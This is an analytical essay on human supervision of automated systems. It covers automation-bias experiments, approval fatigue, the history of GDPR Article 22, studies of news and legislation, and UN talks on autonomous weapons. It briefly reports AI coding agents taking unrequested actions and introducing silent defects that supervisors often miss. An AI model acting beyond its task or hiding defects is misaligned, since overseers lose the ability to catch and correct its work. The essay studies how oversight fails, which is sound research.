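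### What a supervisor needs

*Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system if they lack knowledge, authority, time, information or independence. The experiments support some of these conditions and suggest that feedback and the frequency of errors also matter.

In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Still, those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task without typing, which fits with stopping to read and think, something a supervisor with a few seconds per case cannot do.

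**Workload.** People who see one request after another start to approve them without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, have identified this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions. That seems right in principle, but fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, the people who wrote rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, and stopped fewer of the unrequested actions. The groups also differed in other ways, so the smaller number of requests may not be the cause.

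A reviewer who sees only the data that went into a score can do little except recalculate it, usually less well, but one who has other information can do more. HIIG, the Berlin institute where Kettemann and Efferenn work, describes credit analysts who review unclear loan applications and can consider things the software overlooks. For example, an applicant's income may have dropped because of parental leave, or the applicant may own property that could secure the loan. Here the software would be too strict, and a person could prevent an unjustified refusal. The description doesn't include figures on how often analysts are right, but it gives good reason to expect a person to help even when the software is more accurate overall.

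**Skill.** Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the knee and mammogram studies also found that expertise protected people. Experience with AI agents made no difference in the coding experiment, so training people to use the tool is probably a poor substitute for knowing the subject. Skill can also fade with automation. Mitchell and colleagues revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They recommend rotating supervisors and having them practice to preserve their skills.

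**Frequency of errors.** A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the exact rates are unreliable. The pattern is still worrying for jobs in which the machine almost never fails. If a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and its supervisor checks 200 a day, the supervisor encounters a mistake about once a working week. Drivers who stop watching the road in partly automated cars face an extreme version of this problem.

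Participants in the coding experiment got feedback on their solutions after three tasks. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before the feedback and 51 percent after it, though some of the improvement may have come from practice. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they could not judge their own decisions or the AI's without learning the outcomes.

A supervisor who notices an error needs the authority to refuse, and using it must not harm their career. The interviews in the European study suggest that many professionals would defer to their employer even where they formally had the last word. A supervisor who cannot refuse may end up as a moral crumple zone.

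There is less evidence on which remedies work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of other reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without compiling evidence on whether they worked. One promising idea is to hide the machine's advice where it is likely to mislead. In a simulation, the researchers in the knee study calculated that withholding 16 of the 200 diagnoses would have cut cases of automation bias by 41.7 percent and total mistakes by 8.6 percent. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also a simulation, found that hiding advice helped when the human was stronger, but that showing all of it was better when the machine was stronger. A hospital would therefore have to know which was stronger before adopting the idea.

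### From the laboratory to the job

Laboratory tasks differ from real supervision in ways that could make people look worse or better at it than they are. The clinicians in the knee study had to look for a single injury and never met a patient. In a clinic, a doctor could examine the knee again if the software's answer seemed odd. The hiring professionals in the European study saw only six facts about each applicant, and thought their real strength was judging qualities that such a list leaves out. Experiments that withhold the extra information people have at work will tend to underestimate them.

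Participants in an experiment know they are being studied and work for an hour or two on a task with an unusually high rate of errors, whereas a real supervisor may have done the job for years, with a queue of cases waiting and hardly any errors to find. The editorial published with the trial of biased AI predictions warned that time pressure in clinics would probably make automation bias worse. Few of these studies followed anyone for longer than a few weeks, so the claim that supervising machines erodes the skills it requires is plausible but poorly tested.

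Vaccaro and colleagues add that the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble the way organisations use AI. Their 2024 analysis also left out tasks that people or AI cannot do alone, where a combination might be most useful. None of the experiments above tested someone supervising a weapon, so applying the results to weapons means assuming that soldiers supervising them behave roughly like radiologists or programmers.

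An organisation can measure its own supervisors instead of relying on such comparisons. A bank could add old applications with known outcomes to an employee's queue, some of them with a deliberately wrong recommendation. It could then count how many wrong recommendations the employee corrects and how many right ones the employee overturns. Those two rates, together with the software's accuracy, would show whether the employee makes the decisions more accurate. They would also provide the evidence needed for Wilson and colleagues' test for humanwashing.

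## Whether news coverage comes before laws: statistics and legislative histories

Several laws require a person to supervise a machine, although experiments show that supervisors often miss its errors. If news coverage led legislators to write these rules, it must have come before them and affected their content. Researchers can use statistics to test the order for many topics at once, and legislative histories to learn who proposed a particular clause and why.

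### Predicting laws from news

The usual statistical tool is the Granger test, devised by the economist Clive Granger. It checks whether the past values of one series of numbers help to predict another series better than that series' own past does alone. For example, a researcher could predict how many drone laws Congress passes each year, first using only the previous year's number of drone laws, and then adding the previous year's number of news articles on drones. The second prediction uses more information, so it always fits past data at least as well as the first. The researcher therefore has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

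With n yearly observations, the test statistic is F = (E₁ − E₂) / (E₂ / (n − 3)), where E₁ and E₂ are the sums of squared errors of the two predictions. If the news adds nothing, F averages about 1 and exceeds a critical value only 5 percent of the time. When F is above that value, researchers say that the news "Granger-causes" the laws.

The word "causes" is misleading here. Yesterday's weather forecast helps predict today's rain, even for someone who knows whether it rained yesterday, but the forecast doesn't cause the rain. Similarly, news coverage may predict what Congress does without causing it, if reporters write about a subject because they expect Congress to act on it.

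### Forty-two percent of laws

Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018), in *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, applied the test to nearly 100,000 articles from sources including the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. The articles covered about fifty topics, including drones, surveillance and children's privacy. The researchers looked for periods when a topic got many similar articles. About 42 percent of federal laws followed such a period. The median F statistic was 5.63, above the critical value of 4.45.

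If the test looked back one year, a critical value of 4.45 corresponds to about 20 yearly observations. An F of 5.63 would then mean that adding news coverage reduced the squared prediction error by about a quarter, and chance alone would produce an F that large about 3 times in 100. That would be respectable for a single well-chosen test, but Congress may pass only one or two major laws on a topic in 20 years, so a single coincidence can determine the test's result.

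Annual data also make it hard to tell whether coverage came before a law. Sheshadri and colleagues report that news on children's privacy doubled between 1995 and 1999, and they describe this burst as preceding the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Congress passed the act in 1998, so part of the burst came after the law, and some of the 1998 articles may have been about the bill itself.

The 42 percent figure means little unless we know how often laws would follow a burst of coverage by chance. Suppose a topic had three well-separated bursts in 25 years, and a law counted as following a burst if one had occurred in the previous three years. Nine of the 25 years would qualify, so laws passed at random dates would follow a burst 36 percent of the time, and 42 percent would be unremarkable. If each topic had a single burst and the law had to come the next year, the chance rate would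 be 4 percent, and 42 percent would be striking. The paper reports neither the chance rate nor the number of laws behind the percentage. Even taken at face value, the figure means that most of the laws did not follow a burst.

Some events also lead to both news coverage and laws. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Members of Congress introduced the USA Freedom Act that October, and Congress passed it in 2015. Articles on surveillance multiplied and became more alike because many of them were about Snowden. The test would give the same result even if legislators had reacted to the revelations themselves and ignored how newspapers described them.

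A peer-reviewed version, *The public and legislative impact of hyperconcentrated topic news* (Sheshadri and Singh, 2019), made more modest claims. It dropped the 42 percent figure from the main text and presented eight cases, seven American and one British. Sheshadri and Singh had picked topics with both a law and an apparent burst of news, so the cases cannot show how often a burst is followed by no law. To check whether politicians were leading the press, they counted mentions of each topic in the two American parties' platforms. This was a weak check, because parties write platforms only every four years and these never mentioned drones or children's privacy. Sheshadri and Singh acknowledge that their analysis "does not disprove reverse causality".

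### Volume is not framing

Despite the first paper's title, its main figures concern how many articles appeared and how similar they were, which is closer to agenda-setting than to framing. To measure framing, Sheshadri and Singh counted negative adjectives and adverbs, which they thought could not state facts, though "deadly" in "a deadly crash" does. Their measure also fell between 2004 and 2005 for smoking, children's privacy and LGBT rights, which are unrelated topics. They suspect that their data source caused this fall, yet it is central to their LGBT rights example of framing changing public opinion. Sheshadri's 2019 dissertation identifies only two topics in which a change of framing came before substantial legislative activity.

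The drone example shows that such counts reveal little about the content of a law. The 2019 paper treats a rise in drone news as a precursor of a 2012 law on civilian drones, but its search term was simply "drones", so the count could include articles about military strikes. An earlier draft by the same team, *Framing Matters* (2018), dated the first American drone legislation to 2015 and found a peak in coverage that year. It tested its predictions on only eight years. Neither version recorded what the laws required, so a law demanding a human pilot for every flight would have counted the same as one subsidising pilotless deliveries.

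### Better evidence, but not about laws

An experiment can separate the effect of news from the effect of events. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, which published articles on agreed subjects at randomly assigned times. Over the following week, people posted about 13,000 extra Twitter messages on the broad policy areas the articles covered, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. The researchers measured public discussion but not legislation.

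Politicians and news outlets pay attention to similar issues. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) found correlations of 0.52 for Democrats and 0.63 for Republicans between the issues that members of Congress and media outlets discussed. They point out that this doesn't show who was following whom.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used weekly data on AI from 2017 to 2019, covering 5,773 *New York Times* articles, 1,477 Twitter messages by members of Congress and 4.9 million by other users. In weeks when the newspaper published one standard deviation more articles on AI than usual, members of Congress posted about 13 percent more messages about it. But the relationship ran both ways, since the newspaper also published about 8.5 percent more articles in weeks when Congress posted unusually often. When Schiff analysed the newspaper,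 Congress and the public together, the newspaper's effect on Congress was borderline, and its confidence interval included zero.

Schiff also tested framing directly by counting messages and articles that used words associated with innovation, ethics or international competition. Coverage that mentioned innovation predicted more messages about innovation from Congress. For ethics, the estimated increase was about 14 percent but not statistically significant. Members of Congress averaged only two messages a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Human control would be only a small part of that category.

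*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on state legislators that tested the complaint that simple stories crowd out technical information. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and others only described the think tank. Stories increased engagement by 34 percent, and expert information increased it by 28 percent. Legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic framings. Stories evidently can win legislators' attention, but expert information did almost as well. However, the experiment used emails from a think tank rather than news coverage, and engaging with an email does not mean a legislator will draft a bill.

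### A clause from 1976

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes entirely by itself. The idea is about forty years older than the regulation, so it predates the alarm about algorithms in the 2010s.

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) recounts how a news report in the 1970s helped bring about France's data protection law of 1978. The report caused a scandal by revealing that the French government planned to link its records on every citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The law also restricted automated decisions, but SAFARI was a system for collecting records. According to Djeffal, the database was the legislators' immediate fear, and they regarded automated decisions as a problem for the future.

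A 1977 parliamentary report gave other reasons for the restriction. It mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". It described a court's decision as "certainly fallible, but essentially human" (translated by Celeste and De Gregorio in *Digital Humanism*).

Other early data protection rules support the distinction between the scandal and the clause, because they show that fear of databases was not enough to produce a restriction on automated decisions. The German state of Hesse, West Germany and the Council of Europe all adopted rules in response to the spread of computerised records, but none restricted automated decisions at the time. The French text later became the model for the rest of Europe.

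| Year | Text | Rule on important decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | French government bill | Courts and public authorities may not rely solely on automated processing |
| 1978 | French law | The rule also covers private organisations, and courts may not rely even partly on automated personality profiles |
| 1990 | European Commission's first proposal | A general ban on automated decisions |
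| 1995 | EU directive, Article 15 | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions |
| 2014 | European Parliament's draft of the GDPR | The rule also covers "predominantly" automated decisions and requires human assessment |
| 2016 | GDPR, Article 22 | The rule covers only solely automated decisions, with exceptions |

Celeste and De Gregorio call the 1995 article a direct legacy of French law and say that Article 22 essentially repeats it. They also argue that the rule suited values that European countries shared, such as human dignity. Those shared values may explain why the EU kept the rule, but not why only France had written one.

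In 1992, the European Commission warned that a human decision-maker may give a computer's output too much weight because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". It was describing automation bias, a weakness of human supervision, more than twenty years before the GDPR. The Commission presented this as a danger that might become serious in the future, much as the French legislators had done.

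Recent coverage could still have affected how the old clause changed, but not all of the changes made it stricter. The final GDPR dropped the Parliament's word "predominantly", and according to Lanna (2026), in *France*, it let national legislators authorise automated decisions by public authorities that French law had previously forbidden.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Its history is shorter, so we can rule out fewer explanations from the dates. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements and distinguished humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command". The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a duty of human oversight.

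The duty was therefore in a published draft about 19 months before ChatGPT's release. *An Alien in the Newsroom* found roughly five times as many headlines on AI after the release, but that surge came too late to have produced the clause. Earlier coverage might have influenced the experts, since Crépel and Cardon found "human oversight" among the prominent terms in critical articles from 2015 to 2019. But the experts could also have taken the idea from engineering or from the debate on weapons, where phrases like "human in the loop" were already common.

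Tolepbergen's (2023) master's thesis, *European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, compares the Commission's language with that of the press. It analyses 18 Commission texts and 53 articles from the *Financial Times*, *Politico*, the *Economist* and Reuters, outlets that decision-makers in Brussels had named as influential. All the Commission's frames favoured regulation and mentioned AI's benefits. The press wrote more about unintended harm, but 31 of the 53 articles fell under frames with advice to the EU to plan its rules carefully or not to rush.

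The thesis lists "human control" among its keywords for the Commission but not among those for the press, which include "facial recognition", "black box" and "surveillance". This suggests that the Commission did not get the phrase from newspapers, but the evidence is weak because the keywords are not a full word count and a single person coded the texts. Tolepbergen also set out to examine the Commission's influence on the press and did not test the reverse. The sample left out popular newspapers, which might have used more dramatic language.

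### Other sources of control clauses

Copying from earlier texts explains the wording of Article 22 better than news coverage does, and it may also explain why similar rules exist far beyond the EU. Djeffal reprints provisions from countries including Russia, Senegal and Uruguay, whose laws date from 2006 to 2008. Newspapers in such different countries probably did not lead legislators independently to similar wording, whereas a drafter can easily borrow a clause from a foreign law. Copying does not explain why a legislature acts in a particular year, though, or why it keeps one clause and drops another.

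Lobbying could explain some of the changes. Companies that use automated decisions would prefer "solely" to "solely or predominantly", because the narrower rule covers fewer of their systems. The final wording of Article 22 fits that preference. But it was also a compromise between the Parliament, the Commission and the member states, and the Commission had argued that rules on profiling should not hamper useful services. To show that lobbying changed the wording, a researcher would have to match companies' submissions to changes in the draft.

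Unions have an interest in rules that preserve jobs, such as a requirement for a driver in every truck. They have less direct interest in a rule on credit decisions, and they do not appear in either account of Article 22's origins.

Courts seem to have mattered more after the clause existed. In 1983, Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to control information about oneself and warned about computerised personality profiles, but Celeste and De Gregorio note that it did not directly address automated decisions. Decades later, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. De Cooman discusses the questions the case raised, including what counts as a "decision" when a process has several steps. A court can therefore change what a control clause requires without anyone rewriting it.

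Disasters and scandals can explain the timing of laws. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of Swiss flood policy, draws on the theory of "focusing events", which attract both media coverage and parliamentary attention. Because such events could cause both, they are the main reason to doubt that the statistical link between news and legislation is causal. But an event may also affect politics partly through the news coverage it gets. Few French citizens could have objected to SAFARI before a reporter revealed it, so the news story probably mattered even though it wasn't the source of the clause on automated decisions.

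## The campaign against "killer robots" and the UN talks: interviews and diplomatic records

Europe's clause on automated decisions was older than most of the news coverage that might have inspired it. By contrast, a coalition of campaigners against autonomous weapons chose the memorable name "killer robots" before governments had held any formal talks. The campaigners repeated the name for more than a decade and tried to secure a treaty based on that framing. Draft texts and diplomats' statements show what happened to the framing in the talks.

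### A name with a demand in it

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published the report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In April 2013, a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Several of these organisations had worked for the treaties that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

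The label "killer robots" was in use before the coalition formed. It appeared in the Human Rights Watch report and, earlier, as the title of a book by the political scientist Armin Krishnan on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. Adding "stop" gave the label three of the four elements Entman expects of a frame: a problem ("robots"), a moral verdict ("killer") and a remedy ("stop"). It still lacks a cause, such as who builds the weapons and why. "Fully autonomous weapons" supplies a problem at most, and an editor would have to explain the term. A new coalition that needed press coverage had an obvious reason to prefer the shorter name.

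### Terminators and RoboCops

Carpenter, who had tested the label in a survey, also interviewed leading campaigners and took part in key campaign events as an observer for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She wanted to know how science fiction relates to real efforts to prohibit these weapons, a question that other scholars had mostly discussed without such evidence.

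Her article builds on "constitutive" theories about how stories shape the ideas people use to understand an issue. A diplomat who has seen *The Terminator* may find it easier to imagine a weapon that picks its own targets, even if the film has no effect on how the diplomat votes. Interviews suit this question better than counts of headlines because campaigners can explain why they chose or avoided a comparison, but campaigners also have an interest in not seeming alarmist.

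Some of the headlines and campaign posts that Carpenter cites show how early journalists turned to films. The *Economist* ran the headline "Terminator or Robocop?" in May 2013, a month after the campaign's launch. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" nine months later, so that post, at least, did not prompt the *Economist*'s comparison. In May 2014, however, Wareham wrote "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch six days before the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations".

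The titles are some evidence against the idea that campaigners had to persuade reluctant reporters to use film imagery, but a few titles can't establish who influenced whom. The campaign had also encouraged such imagery by putting "killer robots" in its name.

### Whether the name demonises autonomy

The law professor Gregory McNeal published an early criticism of the name "killer robots" in *Forbes* in 2013, under the title "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme". Critics object that the name makes autonomy itself sound murderous. "Killer" suggests an intention, which a missile does not have, and "robot" suggests a single kind of machine. Using the name also prejudges whether software could hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, which engineers might be able to find out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for pursuing that possibility. If Arkin is right, stopping these weapons could lead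 to more deaths.

Campaigners can reply that people should judge them by what they ask for, and their statements in Geneva are much narrower than their name suggests. The British group Article 36, in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), agreed that a UN text should leave out autonomous systems that are not weapons, as well as weapons under direct human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to diplomats, the lawyer Bonnie Docherty did not use the words "killer robots" and welcomed a draft that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

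This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners oppose autonomy as such, but it is less help to someone who sees only the headline and not the demands. Carpenter's survey suggests, though, that the name "killer robots" does little to change the views of people who already know that the machine would decide whom to kill.

### "Meaningful human control" goes to Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons there in 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at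 CCW GGE*, 2026). That wording left open whether the result would be binding.

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the campaign still uses it. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told diplomats that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful human control over it. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its own military policy. The word "meaningful" does not appear in the draft that the experts took into 2026. They had settled on a phrase that borrows from both sides, though its wording and legal force kept changing.

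| Date | Wording | Role in the text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Part of the description of the weapons covered |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Using a weapon without it is prohibited |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | It "is needed", and states "should ensure" it |
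| September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Governments disagree |

Campaigners did not mind losing the word "meaningful". Article 36 treated the 2024 wording as equivalent to "meaningful human control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch wrote that the substance mattered more than the specific term. It objected that the draft no longer prohibited weapons that lacked such control. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists that prohibition among the contents of the November 2024 version.

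Another loss, which attracted less notice, was the July 2024 draft's coverage of weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". That wording would have included a weapon whose operator presses a button without having time to look. The December 2025 draft covers weapons that work "without intervention by a human operator" and does not mention nominal input. A government could argue that a hurried button press is an intervention, so its weapon falls outside the rules. The earlier wording would have prevented this legal form of humanwashing.

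At the September 2025 session, diplomats were still debating what the new phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), describes a definition Pakistan offered there. Under it, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has done what is feasible to reduce it. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. For example, an officer who sees that a drone is heading for a school but can't recall it has judgement but not control.

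### What the draft would have required

The central sentence of the experts' *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed"; the purpose is to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. The text then lists measures that address many of the questions "human in the loop" leaves out.

| Aspect | What states should do | What stays open |
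|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limit the types, and use the weapons only against "military objects" | Whether "objects" rules out attacks on soldiers |
| Duration | Limit it | How long is too long |
| Area | Keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" | How large it may be |
| Number of attacks | Limit how many the weapon makes by itself | How many |
| Changes during the mission | Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Which changes are significant |
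| Intervention | Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Whether a person must be able to stop the weapon |

The three weapons discussed earlier differed mainly in how much a single human decision covered, which is what this draft regulates. It would not require a person to approve each target for any of the three. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode would probably pass, because it protects one ship from incoming missiles and aircraft, and its crew can switch it off. Horowitz's imagined missile could also pass if it destroyed itself after failing to find a target, even though nobody could override it after launch. The wingmen that hunt bombers would need limits on area, duration and number of attacks set before takeoff.

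The draft also directs states to test the weapons in realistic simulations, give operators understandable displays and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". These measures reflect an understanding of how supervisors fail.

The text gives no figures for how long or over how large an area a weapon may operate. That is defensible, since a safe duration for a gun at sea might be reckless for drones over a city. But a commander could meet the requirement to set a limit by choosing one month and 10,000 square kilometres. The main check is that those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects "adequately", a word somebody would have to interpret afterwards. Most of the measures are also ones that states "should" take, which is weaker than the "must" in the passages on investigating violations.

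The Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted the detail kept and two rules added. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing attacks only on things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between would not detect the change. The July 2026 draft had dropped an earlier version of the restriction on targets.

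### The September deletions

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a report by consensus. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft and found that negotiators had deleted, among other things:

- the limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself
- the rule against changing targets or mission parameters without a person's action or approval
- the ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit
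- the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that AI and robotics researchers already use them, and supplied definitions. Traceability, for instance, means recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed, but said that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

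The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects met two conflicting objections. The United States called it redundant because another clause already required compliance with international law. Israel thought it went further than existing law, which requires an attacker to make a reasonable assessment with the information available, not to foresee everything a weapon will do. Israel's concern is real, since any commander can face surprises on the battlefield. But the clause required foresight only "as required by" the laws of war, and Austria pointed out that no delegation had questioned it in years of drafting.

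States also disagreed over the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which Hankyoreh 21 attributes to the United States and others. Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that resisted it, because "control" on its own might be control by a machine. Docherty had urged diplomats to put "human" before both nouns. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one, saying the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In the same debates, according to another UN transcript, Turkey said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a lawyers' blog post on the report, is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

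This history doesn't fit the complaint that simple slogans produce laws without technical detail. The organisations behind the slogan, together with the Red Cross, defended the detail. The governments that removed it included some with advanced weapons programmes and the expertise to understand it. Their interests explain their preference for a shorter text better than ignorance does, since a limit on the number of attacks would restrict weapons they may want to build.

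### Drones that nobody could call back

In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut without human direction in 2024, while diplomats were still debating wording at the UN. The attack killed at least two soldiers, according to the report. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," he said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones searched a set area and attacked what they found there. His company has not repeated the trial.

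The report relies largely on the account of a man who sells drones, and Craig S. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, qualifies its significance with "if accurate". Tom's Hardware reports in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* that the drones' setting was called "Terminator Mode", a comparison with the film that critics had for years told campaigners and journalists to stop making.

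In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found that people had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*. They also found that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

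These cases shifted the argument from whether such weapons would ever exist to who is to blame for what they do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law assumes a person who intends a particular attack. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Once jamming cuts the radio link, only decisions made before launch can count as human control, and the experts' September report does not close that gap. The opposing view is that whoever launches a weapon is responsible for it, however it steers.

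The Zaporizhzhia case is weaker evidence of a gap in the law than it first appears. If the propane tanks served only civilians, targeting them was unlawful whatever guided the drone, and there are people to blame. The case would be harder if a drone sent against a real military target killed bystanders in a way no one could have foreseen. Bakhmut raises a different problem because, if the drones attacked everyone they saw, as Kokhanovskyy said, they presumably could not recognise a soldier trying to surrender.

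The two attacks also test the proposed rules. The Bakhmut drones might have satisfied much of the December draft, apart from its unclear reference to "military objects", because they were confined to a limited area and ten drones that destroy themselves on impact can make at most ten attacks. The Red Cross's ban on targeting people would have forbidden them. That ban would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was aimed at gas tanks, but the restriction to targets that are military by nature would have ruled it out. Requiring a person to approve the launch would have prevented neither attack, since people launched both on purpose.

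The reports probably helped both campaigners, who could now point to deaths, and armies, who could point to jamming, which makes a drone with a human in the loop useless when it loses its signal. Many people also want Ukraine to be able to defend itself. Small Wars Journal reports that a battery of 64 interceptor drones under construction "for now" needs a person only at the last step.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

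According to Automated Decision Research, more than 70 states regarded the experts' work as a basis for negotiations by September 2026, up from 42 a year earlier. Human Rights Watch judged even the weakened report good enough to start from in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

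The decision belonged to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute on the opening day over the rights of observers. At the midpoint, the campaign published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98, a clear majority, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a looser commitment.

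The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording in closed meetings.

| When | What governments would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
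| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia also objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By the early hours, the majority had already dropped any promise of a binding result, and it then dropped "negotiate" too. Løvold clearly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the final text supports the main point of Løvold's account.

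The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only at the end whether its text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States has favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintains that existing law is enough. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations.

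### A majority without a treaty

The name evidently succeeded in one respect, because news organisations still used it to report the outcome of the talks more than thirteen years after the campaign's launch. ABC News published an Associated Press story under the headline *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and Foulkes (2026) covered the talks for the American broadcaster NPR in *Killer robots*. Human Rights Watch uses two terms, "autonomous weapons systems" in the statement Docherty read to diplomats on 1 September and "killer robots" in its own headline six days later.

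It is much harder to show that the frame produced the majority. Polls that used plainer wording also found the public opposed to these weapons, and governments had their own motives. A country with no prospect of building autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them. In the spring of 2013, when the campaign was starting, the UN human rights expert Christof Heyns also called on governments to halt work on these weapons, using the more technical term "lethal autonomous robotics".

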